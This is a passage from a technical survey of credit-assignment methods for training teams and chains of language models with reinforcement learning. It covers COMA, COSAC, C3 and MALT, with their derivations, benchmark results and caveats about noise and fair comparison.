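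On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, against 30.8% for MATPO, which trains the same kind of planner and workers on shared reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8% on 200 test questions. On the FRAMES benchmark, it rose only from 37.1% to 37.3%. Crediting only the planner raised MuSiQue accuracy to 47.6%, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, so most of the gain appeared only with both. Even after training, masking changed the verdict for only about one in six worker calls, with 13.0% of calls helping and 4.4% hurting.

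*Who Deserves the Reward?* also prints some complete runs, one of which shows the removal shift. Asked what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931, the planner sent a worker to search, got 92% and passed. In the masked run, the planner detected that the search result was missing, wrote that it would have to rely on "known historical facts", and guessed 85%. The worker's credit of 1 measures the search result against the planner's recall, so it does not show whether this worker searched better or worse than usual.

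Another run shows what happens when the grader is wrong. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson had been governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the final answer repeated this. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this as a harmful worker, its term for one with negative credit, so the grader must have failed that answer and passed the one written without the worker's report. SHARP gives −1 to the worker that supplied the accurate information, whereas shared reward would have given every role in that run 0.

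## Counterfactual baselines from critics and fitted reward models

The average reward over all the actions an agent could have taken makes a good baseline, but measuring it requires a new run for each alternative. A learned model can predict those rewards instead. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) uses such a model for units in the video game StarCraft, where nobody can rewind a battle to try a different move.

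### COMA

Their method, COMA, trains a central critic, a network that predicts the team's reward $Q(s,u)$ from the state of the game $s$ and the actions $u$ of all the units. Only training needs the critic, so it can take the whole map as input even though each unit acts on what lies within its own range. Unit $k$'s credit signal is

$$A_k = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u'} \pi_k(u' \mid h_k)\, Q(s, u_{-k}, u').$$

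The sum is the same average as in the aristocrat utility, with the critic's predictions in place of rewards. The critic takes the other units' actions as input and outputs one prediction for each action unit $k$ could take, so a single pass gives all the predictions in the sum. With five units and ten actions each, this critic needs 10 outputs, while a critic with one output per joint action would need 100,000.

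Subtracting the sum doesn't change the average update, because the sum doesn't depend on what unit $k$ did. But the first term is also a prediction, and it does depend on the unit's action, so an error in it can push the unit's update in the wrong direction. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the actual reward minus a critic's prediction gives the correct gradient on average, however inaccurate the critic is, as long as the critic's input excludes the agent's own output. The guarantee doesn't cover the difference between two predictions when one of them uses that output. So Foerster and colleagues' proof that COMA converges puts conditions on the critic as well as on the policies.

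They trained 35 teams per method in each of four battles. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

| Battle | COMA | Central critic, ordinary value baseline | Separate local critics (better of two versions) | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

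The two central-critic columns differ only in the baseline, so the counterfactual average added 4 to 10 points. But in the last battle, a simple rule (run into range, then shoot one enemy at a time) beat the average COMA team.

### From moves to messages

COMA's critic needs an output for every possible action. This is feasible for a StarCraft unit, which chooses from a short list of moves and targets, but not for a 200-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which has $10^{1000}$ possibilities. *Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the number of actions by treating each word position as an agent and averaging the reward over every word that could go there. This assigns credit to single words but does not measure the value of a whole plan.

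A network can learn the average without listing the agent's possible actions. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a baseline network on what every agent observed and what the other agents did. Because the input leaves out the agent's own action, the best-fitting prediction is the average over the actions the agent might have taken. They tested the method, MA-POCA, in games where agents can drop out early. In one, an agent has to die slaying a dragon so that its teammates can pick up a key, and it must learn from a reward that arrives after its death. MA-POCA matched or slightly beat COMA on ordinary tasks and learned much faster on those where agents drop out early.

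Like the agent that died, a planner always finishes before the reward arrives. But neither method can be applied to a chain unchanged, because both hold the later messages fixed, and the planner's baseline must not depend on the answer. Without the later messages as input, the baseline is a prediction from the text that the stage had read, which is the ordinary value network of MAPPO.

A critic can still help with the other half of the advantage, the expected reward once the message exists. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes MAAC, a method for teams of language models in which a critic predicts the reward from everything written so far. The credit for a turn is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it, plus any reward received in between, and every agent active in that turn gets the same credit. In a chain, where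 one stage writes at a time, this credit would estimate that stage's advantage. The estimate's accuracy depends on the critic's, and the same paper reports that MAAC has trouble extracting the relevant facts from long histories.

### The sequential aristocrat utility

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, work out what the aristocrat utility should become when agents act in a fixed order. Stage $k$ has read $h_k$, and its baseline $b$ may use nothing else. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k, m_k]$ be the expected reward once the stage has written its message, averaged over whatever the later stages do. They choose the baseline that makes $Z - b$ as small as possible in mean square:

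$$\mathbb{E}[(Z-b)^2 \mid h_k] = \operatorname{Var}(Z \mid h_k) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid h_k] - b\bigr)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $b$, and it is zero when $b = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid h_k] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k]$. The reward minus this baseline is the sequential aristocrat utility. Averaged over the later stages, it is the expected reward given the messages up to and including this stage, minus the expected reward given only the earlier ones, which is the same advantage $A_k$ as before, derived differently. COSAC estimates this advantage without a critic network and without grading any extra answers.

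### How COSAC works

For each question, COSAC goes through five steps:

1. It runs the chain $N$ times and grades each result.
2. It sorts each stage's messages into a few categories and fits a model that predicts the reward from the categories.
3. For each run and each stage $k$, the later stages write $L$ new continuations after $m_k$, and the fitted model predicts the reward of each.
4. It subtracts the average prediction for continuations that start just before $m_k$. It already has these, since they are the ones it drawn up for stage $k-1$. For the first stage, the $N$ original runs serve.
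5. It updates the stages in order, from first to last, multiplying each stage's update by its credit.

In the basic version the fitted model is a sum with one term per stage,

$$\hat f(m_1,\dots,m_K) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat\varphi_j(m_j),$$

where $\hat\varphi_j$ is a number for each category of stage $j$'s messages. COSAC finds these numbers by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

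$$\hat\varphi = (\lambda I + F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top r.$$

Here $r$ lists the $N$ rewards, and $F$ has one row per run, with a 1 for each category that occurred in that run and a 0 elsewhere. Plain least squares has no unique solution, because adding a constant to all of one stage's numbers and subtracting it from all of another's leaves every prediction the same. The penalty $\lambda$ makes the solution unique and also steadies the estimates for rare categories.

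When COSAC subtracts the two sets of predictions, the terms for earlier stages cancel, because both sets share the same earlier messages. Two parts are left:

$$\hat A_k = \underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(m_k) - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k \mid h_k]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid h_k, m_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid h_k]\bigr)}_{\text{downstream effect}}.$$

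The direct effect compares this message's own term with the average for messages the stage might have written. The downstream effect adds up how far the message shifts the later stages towards better or worse categories. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) had earlier divided an action's effect similarly, into a part that passes through later agents' choices and a part that passes through the environment. That paper used the division to explain outcomes afterwards, whereas COSAC trains on it.

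Updating the stages from first to last saves some work, because stage $k$'s credit depends only on itself and the later stages, none of which has changed when stage $k$ is updated. The earlier stages have changed, so the stored runs no longer show what they would write now. HA-GRPO, a rival method, corrects for this by reweighting each run with one ratio for every stage already updated. These ratios are multiplied together, so the variance can grow exponentially with their number. COSAC omits this correction, so each stage trains on messages from slightly outdated versions of the earlier stages.

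### What an additive model misses

In the planner and writer example, an answer passes only if the plan is sound and the writing is careful. With plenty of data, the best additive fit is −1/4, plus 1/2 for a sound plan, plus 1/2 for careful writing.

| Run | Reward | Additive fit | Planner: true / fitted credit | Writer: true / fitted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, careful writing | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 / +1/4 | +1/2 / +1/4 |
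| Sound plan, careless writing | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 / +1/4 | −1/2 / −1/4 |
| Poor plan, careful writing | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 / −1/4 | 0 / +1/4 |
| Poor plan, careless writing | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 / −1/4 | 0 / −1/4 |

The planner's credit is exact because it averages over the writer's choices anyway, but the writer's credit is wrong in every row. The writer gets half of what care is worth after a sound plan, and the same amount after a poor plan, when care is worth nothing.

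The choice of categories matters as much as the form of the model. Suppose COSAC sorted the writer's messages into acceptable and unacceptable answers instead of careful and careless ones. The answer's category would then determine the reward, the additive model would fit perfectly, and both credits would be right. The planner's +1/4 would also move from the direct effect to the downstream effect, although nothing about the chain had changed. The split between direct and downstream effects therefore depends on how one sorts the messages, and it is risky to read it as a fact about what each model contributed.

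Deshmukh and colleagues bound the error in a stage's credit by the sum of two terms. One measures how much the fitted reward model's error varies with that stage's message. The other is the model's largest error multiplied by how strongly the message affects what later stages write. Both terms are zero if the model fits exactly. If it doesn't, its error changes what a stage is rewarded for, and using more continuations will not remove that error. COSAC is therefore meant to follow the gradient of the shared reward but isn't guaranteed to. Their bound on the variance also grows with the number of later stages, so it is loosest for the planner.

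### Results with known credits

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on an artificial bandit task in which up to 16 agents each pick one of four actions after seeing the earlier picks. They knew the reward function, so they could compute every agent's true advantage. With 16 agents and 16 runs per batch, the mean squared error of COSAC's advantage estimates was about 30 times smaller than that of MAGRPO's.

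The gain in learning was much smaller. The next table shows regret, a normalised measure of reward lost during training, averaged over tasks that differ in how much the agents interact.

| Agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

With two agents, shared reward did best. With four, it and COSAC were level, and with ten, COSAC's regret was 18% lower. Every method had the same budget of graded runs, but COSAC's 64 continuations per agent in each run did not count towards it. Chen and colleagues' method grades its reruns, so it made fewer updates within the budget, and its regret was roughly two to three times COSAC's. Counting only graded runs makes sense if grading is expensive, as it is when people do it, but it favours COSAC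 if the grader is a quick program and generating text takes most of the compute.

Including the downstream effect clearly helped when later agents mostly copied earlier ones. When earlier picks had no systematic influence on later ones, leaving it out did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. A chain in which the grader sees only the answer is closer to the copying case, because a plan can affect the grade only through what the writer does with it.

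An additive model can fail badly in a separate two-agent game. Each agent picks one of four numbered actions, the second after seeing the first's pick, and the team earns +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. No single pick is good or bad in itself, so separate terms for each agent's pick can't capture the reward. COSAC can add a term for every pair of picks, fitted by the same regression without further grading.

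| Even-or-odd game | Separate terms | With pairwise terms | MAGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward variance predicted on new runs | 0.18 | 0.64 | – |
| Error in first agent's credit | 0.24 | 0.11 | – |
| Error in second agent's credit | 1.74 | 0.64 | – |
| Regret | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.104 |

With the wrong reward model, learning was slower under COSAC than under the plain shared reward. The later agent's credit was the most distorted, as in the planner and writer example. But in a version of the game with purely additive rewards, where there are no interactions to model, pairwise terms raised COSAC's regret from 0.160 to 0.183, still below MAGRPO's 0.215.

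### Results with language models

Deshmukh and colleagues then trained teams of four language models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice science questions from the ARC collection. Each model read the earlier models' reasoning and answers before giving its own. The categories were the answer letters, plus one for no answer. The reward was one of three: the fraction of models that were right, the fraction that agreed (counted only if the most common answer was right), or an even mixture of the two.

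In one run, the question was which material spreads out to fill a larger container. The four models answered air, water, water and air. The correct answer is air. The reward of 0.5 was close to the average for the group of runs, so MAGRPO gave all four models the same signal, −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138.

COSAC had a higher average reward over training than MAGRPO under all three rewards: 0.721 against 0.663 for agreement, 0.747 against 0.689 for the mixture, and 0.757 against 0.738 for individual correctness. By the end of training, MAGRPO was slightly ahead on individual correctness (0.922 against 0.903), though within the error bars. Each team trained on a single question 25 times, so these numbers measure how fast a team learns one answer, not whether it gets better at science. The setting also suits COSAC unusually well, because the grader reads every model's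 answer letter and the letters are the categories.

The coding experiment is much closer to an ordinary chain. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, each with 1.7 billion parameters, worked in turn on short Python tasks from the MBPP collection, and the tests were run only on the final program. To sort free text into categories, COSAC converted each message into a vector with a small fixed network and grouped similar vectors, using four to eight groups per stage. It fitted a term for each group and for each pair of groups from different stages. With eight groups per stage, that makes 416 coefficients, but a whole training run produced only 360 graded programs to fit them to, so the fit depends heavily on the ridge penalty.

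Average reward over training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO, so COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score was 61% smaller. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward, with COSAC averaging 0.964 and MAGRPO 0.305. COSAC was ahead on four of the ten tasks, level on two and behind on four, and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 paired runs. The test for a difference gave p = 0.051, and Deshmukh and colleagues call it exploratory.

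Two other differences between the methods make the comparison harder to interpret. Because of COSAC's continuations, the stages wrote about seven times as many messages per graded program. COSAC also used four times MAGRPO's learning rate, to offset credits about a quarter of the size. The ARC experiment used the AdamW optimiser, which already rescales each update by the typical size of recent ones. If the coding experiment used it too, the smaller credits needed no offset, and some of the gain may come from larger steps.

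### Three sources of gradient noise

Better credit estimates improved learning much less than they improved accuracy, and Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis of gradient noise helps to explain why. In a chain, write a stage's credit signal as $\bar R - b + \zeta$, where $\bar R = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k, m_k]$ is the true expected reward after its message, $b$ is a baseline that depends only on $h_k$, and $\zeta$ is whatever error remains, with mean zero. The variance of the update, summed over all weights, is then

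$$\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\psi_k(\bar R - b^*)\bigr)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\psi_k\|^2 (b-b^*)^2\bigr]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\psi_k\|^2 \zeta^2\bigr]}_{\text{estimation noise}}.$$

The best baseline, $b^*$, is the expected reward given $h_k$, with each message weighted by the squared length of its $\psi_k$. The irreducible part of the gradient's variance remains even with perfect credit, because different messages move the weights in different directions. Baseline mismatch comes from subtracting a baseline other than $b^*$. Estimation noise is all other run-to-run variation in the signal, including randomness in later stages.

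Under plain shared reward, the planner and the writer in the example each have an update variance of 3/64, but it comes from different places:

| Stage | Irreducible | Baseline mismatch | Estimation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 1/64 | 2/64 |
| Writer | 1/64 | 2/64 | 0 |

A baseline can remove the mismatch for both stages, but it leaves the planner with 2/64 of estimation noise, which comes from randomness in the writer's output. COSAC's continuations are meant to reduce that remaining noise, but they introduce the fitted model's errors.

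Ben-Gal and Tong also suggest getting many baselines from one critic by hiding a random subset of the agents' outputs from it during training, so that it learns to predict the reward from the rest. As long as the prediction used for an agent is made without that agent's output, a poor critic increases the mismatch but cannot bias the update.

Less noise should mainly allow larger steps. By a standard argument, the largest step that is sure to improve the average reward is inversely proportional to the mean squared length of the update, which noise increases. If the noise is already modest or the learning rate is low, reducing the noise further may make no visible difference.

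### Noise measurements on GSM8K

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with agents that worked in parallel rather than in a chain. Three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each with its own instructions and separately trained weights, answered every problem without seeing the others' answers. A learned router picked one answer, and only that answer was graded.

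An agent's removal credit here is the expected reward with its answer available to the router, minus the expected reward without it. Computing it exactly takes the grades of all three answers. Ben-Gal and Tong's estimate instead predicts each answer's reward, $\hat\mu_j$, and corrects the prediction whenever the router picks that answer:

$$\hat g_j = \hat\mu_j + \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{router picks } j]}{p_j}\,(R - \hat\mu_j).$$

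Dividing by the router's probability $p_j$ makes the estimate correct on average. But if the router picks an answer 1% of the time, any error in the prediction is multiplied by 100 when it does. A hybrid signal drops the division from the baseline. It still gives the correct gradient, but its estimate of the removal credit is biased.

The table gives the mean squared update relative to shared reward, so values below 1 mean smaller updates than under shared reward. The measurements cover three training runs and three lists of problems.

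| Signal | Update 25 | Update 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal credit (all answers graded) | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal credit | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Reward only for the agent picked (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The exact and estimated credits have the same baseline, so the gap between them is all estimation noise. This noise grew very large during training because the router became confident and some of its probabilities became tiny. The hybrid avoided this, but it also needed a good predictor. For $\hat\mu_j$, it used the share of the other answers to the same problem that reached the same number. When it used the router's own learned predictor instead, it was noisier than shared reward, at 1.10.

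The hybrid was less noisy than shared reward until Ben-Gal and Tong applied GRPO's standardisation, which divides each group's signals by their standard deviation. It then became 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. As in CCPO's solo runs, the division magnifies small differences between signals, even when all four graded answers are correct and shared reward gives no update. A method that reduces noise without standardisation may therefore increase it in a system trained with GRPO.

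### Training with three and nine agents

Lower noise did not help the team of three. Over seven paired training runs of 500 updates, without standardisation, accuracy on the 1,319 test problems rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with the estimated removal credit and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences could easily be due to chance, and all four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered about training failed. In one hybrid run, an agent's accuracy fell to 22%. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid at this team size, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise. Shared reward also came out ahead in COSAC's two-agent bandit.

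The larger test used teams of nine, made up of three untrained agents and three identical copies of each of two trainable agents. Of each trainable agent's three copies, one learned from shared reward, one from the removal estimate, and one from the reward only when the router picked it, so all three had the same teammates and the same random draws. The router now picked answers uniformly at random, so no probability fell below 1/9 and dividing by it did little harm. Before training, the removal estimate for one of the trainable agents had 9% as much noise as shared reward, compared with 41% in a team of three.

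The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of copies that collapsed (ended more than five points below the untrained model).

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Removal estimate | Collapsed, shared reward | Collapsed, removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
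| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

In the registered test, which covered the three lowest learning rates, the removal estimate beat shared reward in 24 of 30 pairs (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was twice that of shared reward, as the argument about step sizes predicts. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal estimate led by 5.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 20). Rewarding only the picked agent did nearly as well as the removal estimate, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.071). Rewarding only the picked agent is usually biased, but a random router removes that bias because no agent can make itself more likely to be picked.

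This is the best evidence that a less noisy signal speeds up the training of language models, but a chain could gain less than the experiment suggests. In eight runs out of nine, the shared reward was based on an answer that the agent had no part in. In a chain, every message can influence the answer, so more of the reward is relevant to each stage. The low noise also depended on counting how many other answers reached the same number, and there is no equally simple count for plans or reviews.

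## Factorial rollouts with several messages at every stage

Factorial rollouts sample several messages at each stage of a chain to separate the stages' effects on the reward. For a single question, the planner writes several plans, and the writer completes the task several times from each plan. Critics and fitted reward models predict what would have happened after a different message, but a chain that works only with text can also be run from that message to find out.

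Suppose the planner writes two plans for the same question and the writer answers each plan four times.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Leave-one-out credit for a plan is its average reward minus the average reward of the other plans, so plan A gets +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. Leave-one-out credit for an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same plan. Under plan A, each successful answer gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, because two of the other three answers succeeded. The failed answer gets 0 − 1 = −1, because the other three all succeeded. Under plan B, the one success gets +1 and each failure gets −1/3.

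With a shared reward, the eight runs would form one group. Every success would then receive +4/7 and every failure −4/7, for both the planner and the writer, so the writer's penalty for failing would be the same after the poor plan as after the good one.

Four answers per plan is still a small sample. If the two plans were equally good, four successes out of eight would still split at least this unevenly between them about half the time (34 in 70). The plan credits of ±0.5 are therefore right on average but unreliable on any one question.

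### Nested and crossed designs

The columns of this table have no meaning, because the first answer to plan A and the first answer to plan B were written in response to different plans. Reordering the second row would change nothing. Statisticians call this design nested because each answer belongs to one plan.

In a crossed design, every message from one stage meets every message from another. For the two models that each write half of a program, three versions of each half make nine programs, and a grader can test all nine. Both the rows and the columns now have useful averages, and each version of the first half meets the same three partners. Comparing the versions within a column holds the partner fixed, which is how one would estimate the aristocrat utility from samples. (Statisticians usually reserve the word "factorial" for crossed designs.)

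Chains usually produce nested rollouts because the writer reads the plan before it answers. A developer could pair an answer written for plan A with plan B, but the reward would stay the same because the grader reads only the answer. The writer might also never produce that answer after reading plan B.

Messages can be crossed where a workflow branches. One workflow that Chen and colleagues study has a planner, two solvers that work separately from the same plan, and an integrator that merges their drafts. If each solver wrote three drafts, the integrator would have nine pairs to merge, but the drafts would still be nested under the shared plan.

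### Rerunning the chain from a recorded point

Chen and colleagues build a training method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), on the nested design. It goes through four steps:

1. It runs the chain and records everything that each stage read and wrote.
2. For the stage it wants to credit, it draws $n$ alternative messages from the current model, all in response to the same input.
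3. It resets the chain to the recorded text before that stage, inserts one alternative, and lets the later stages run to the end. It does this $c$ times for each alternative.
4. It compares each alternative's average reward with the average for the others.

In symbols, if $R_{j,i}$ is the reward of the $i$-th run after alternative $j$,

$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} R_{j,i}, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l\neq j}\hat Q_l .$$

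$\hat Q_j$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward after message $j$. The other alternatives are independent draws from the same model, so the average of their estimates is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward before the stage writes anything. The difference between these two expected rewards is the advantage $A_k$. Every alternative is a message the stage could have written, so the removal shift does not arise.

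The number of runs per alternative must not depend on the results. For example, if C3 stopped rerunning a plan as soon as an answer passed, the plan's average would be too high.

The reruns must also start from the same situation as the original run. Chen and colleagues express this as the condition that the trace is the state. Let $\tau$ be the recorded text before stage $k$, $S$ everything that affects what happens next, and $Y$ the later messages. For every message $m$ under test, the condition is

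$$P(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(m_k = m),\, \tau) = P(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(m_k = m),\, S),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter inserts the message.

A chain whose stages read only the question, fixed instructions and earlier messages meets the condition by design. With tools, it depends on what the developers record. If a stage searches the web, the search results have to go into the record. If a component behaves randomly, the rerun can draw from it again, which adds noise but no bias. But if the first run put an item in a real shopping basket, restoring the text leaves the item there, and the rerun starts from a different world. (Even a purely textual replay can differ slightly from the original for numerical reasons.)

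### Precise credit and precise updates

Suppose the reward varies by $\sigma^2$ once the message is fixed, and that $\sigma^2$ is about the same for every alternative. With $B = nc$ finished runs at one stage, the noise in a message's credit is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_j \mid \text{messages}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

The first term comes from the message's own average and the second from the baseline. If the true pass rates of plans A and B are 3/4 and 1/4, $\sigma^2$ is 3/16 for both, and the standard deviation of each plan's credit is 0.31. In six workflows with 2 to 10 stages or turns, Chen and colleagues measured noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the formula's value.

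The number of stages does not appear in the formula, but it matters when the stages share a budget. Eight runs divided evenly over four stages allow two alternatives per stage. Over five stages, they allow fewer than two, which is too few to compare.

For a fixed $B$, the formula is smallest when $n = 2$. That would suggest writing only two plans and spending everything else on continuations. But the formula describes the credit of one message, while an update averages over all the messages, and with two plans it depends heavily on which two the planner happened to write. With a good baseline, the variance of the planner's update is roughly

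$$\frac{V}{n} + \frac{W}{B},$$

where $V$ comes from differences between plans and $W$ from randomness in later stages. For a fixed number of finished runs, only the first term depends on how one divides them, and it gets smaller with more plans.

We can calculate exact numbers for the example of sound plans and careful writing. Each design below uses eight finished runs per question and leave-one-out baselines. The tree designs compare answers written from the same plan, while the design with separate runs compares all eight as one group.

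| Design | Variance of planner's update | Variance of writer's update |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Four plans, two answers each | 0.0078 | 0.0117 |
| Two plans, four answers each | 0.0234 | 0.0104 |

Both trees give both stages a noisier signal than plain shared reward does. For the writer, comparing answers to the same plan removes the noise from which plan was sampled, but half the plans are poor, and the writer learns nothing from answers to a poor plan, however many there are. The tree would do better in a chain where the plan strongly affects the pass rate but not how much careful writing adds to it.

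The trees do require fewer plans, which matters if plans are long. They also give a better measurement of each plan, which helps when ranking or labelling messages. Neither advantage guarantees faster learning per graded answer. In COSAC's bandit task, for example, C3 had high regret.

### Reliability from two stages to ten

Chen and colleagues tested whether C3 ranks messages consistently. At the first stage of each workflow, they sampled four alternative messages for each of 500 questions and finished the run four times from each message. They then ranked the four messages once using the odd-numbered runs and once using the even-numbered runs. The reliability is the average rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

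| Workflow | Reliability | Variance of messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-stage chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3-stage chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two models alternating, 4 turns | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5-stage chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-stage chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

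Reliability falls from 0.64 with two stages to almost zero with ten, though not steadily, since the four-turn workflow is much more reliable than the three-stage chain. Most of the fall occurs because the differences between the messages' true values (third column) shrink by a factor of about 25 from the shortest chain to the longest. The noise in a four-run average only about doubles over the same range, and with pass-or-fail rewards it can never exceed 0.0625.

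The two variances predict all six measured reliabilities to within 0.04. If $S$ is the variance of the true values and $N$ is the noise variance of a four-run average, each half of the runs has noise variance $2N$, and the expected correlation between halves is $S/(S+2N)$. By the same formula, two rankings of the opening messages in the ten-stage chain would need roughly 65 runs per message to reach a correlation of 0.5, compared with one or two in the two-stage chain.

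Length may not be the only cause. The opening stage of the ten-stage chain is a "Reader" that restates the problem, and one correct restatement is probably about as useful as another, whereas the opening stage of the two-stage chain writes the whole plan. Chen and colleagues tested only opening stages, so their measurements can't separate the importance of a stage's job from its distance from the reward. The averages also leave out between 154 and 337 of the 500 questions, because either half of the runs gave all four messages the same score on them.

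### C3 against a critic

Consistent rankings could still be wrong, so Chen and colleagues checked C3's rankings against a separate reference. For 100 held-out questions in the two-stage chain, they ran each of four plans to the end 16 more times and ranked the plans by the results. C3's rankings, based on four runs per plan, had an average correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A second set of 16 runs per plan reached 0.73, so C3 had little room for improvement.

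A critic trained on the results from the other 400 questions reached 0.29, and doubling and quadrupling its data did not close the gap. But the critic was a small text encoder with a layer on top that predicts a number, and it had to judge mathematical plans without working out the solutions. The result is therefore good evidence against critics of that kind, but weaker evidence against a critic as capable as the models in the chain. The critic also needed no runs on the new questions, while C3 needed 16 for each.

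### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-stage chain five times each with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO, using a 4-billion-parameter language model. Each method used eight finished runs per question, which C3 split into two plans with four answers each and the others sampled separately. The table shows percentage accuracy with messages limited to 512 tokens.

| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
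|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3's lead over MAGRPO on MATH500 is large and consistent across training runs (95% interval 7.5 to 9.1 points). The differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. C3 also had the best MATH500 score in a three-stage chain.

The short message limit probably accounts for much of the gain. When messages could run to 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5% on MATH500, above all three trained chains in the table. Training with the longer limit raised this to 88.9% with MAPPO and 89.5% with C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. On AMC 2023, C3 gained more, raising the score from 75.8% to 81.1%, while MAPPO reached 78.3%. However, each method had only one training run with the longer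 limit.

The methods also differed in ways other than the quality of their credit. Four fifths of the messages in C3's updates were answers, compared with half for the other methods. The planner and writer shared the same parameters, so C3's updates gave the writer's gradient four times the weight of the planner's. Each stage's term was correct on average, but the sum of the two terms no longer pointed along the gradient of $J$. Every update used 256 messages, which covered about 26 questions with C3 and 16 with the other methods. Given the variances calculated above, any of these differences could have contributed as much to the results as the better credit.

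### Preference pairs from a tree

Before C3, *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sampled a tree of messages to train a chain of three language models: a generator that answers a question, a verifier that criticises the answer, and a refiner that writes the final version. Sampling $n$ messages at each step gives $n^3$ finished runs per question, or 27 when $n = 3$. A refined answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A criticism's value is the average value of the refinements that followed it, and a first answer's value is the average value of its criticisms.

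So far this is the same averaging as in C3, but MALT then labels messages with a value above 0.5 as correct and the rest as incorrect. It builds preference pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect message written in response to the same input. All three models first learn to imitate the correct messages. The verifier and refiner then train on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred message relative to the rejected one. The generator skips this step because it brought no improvement.

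Pairing messages with the same input keeps an earlier stage's luck out of the comparison, as the nested table does. But the labels don't record how large the difference is. On a hard question, a first answer that leads to success 40% of the time gets the same label as one that never does. On an easy question, success rates of 60% and 100% get the same label. Motwani and colleagues argue that training on the labels raises the expected value, but it does not follow the gradient of $J$, because an improvement that stays on one side of 0.5 doesn't change the label.

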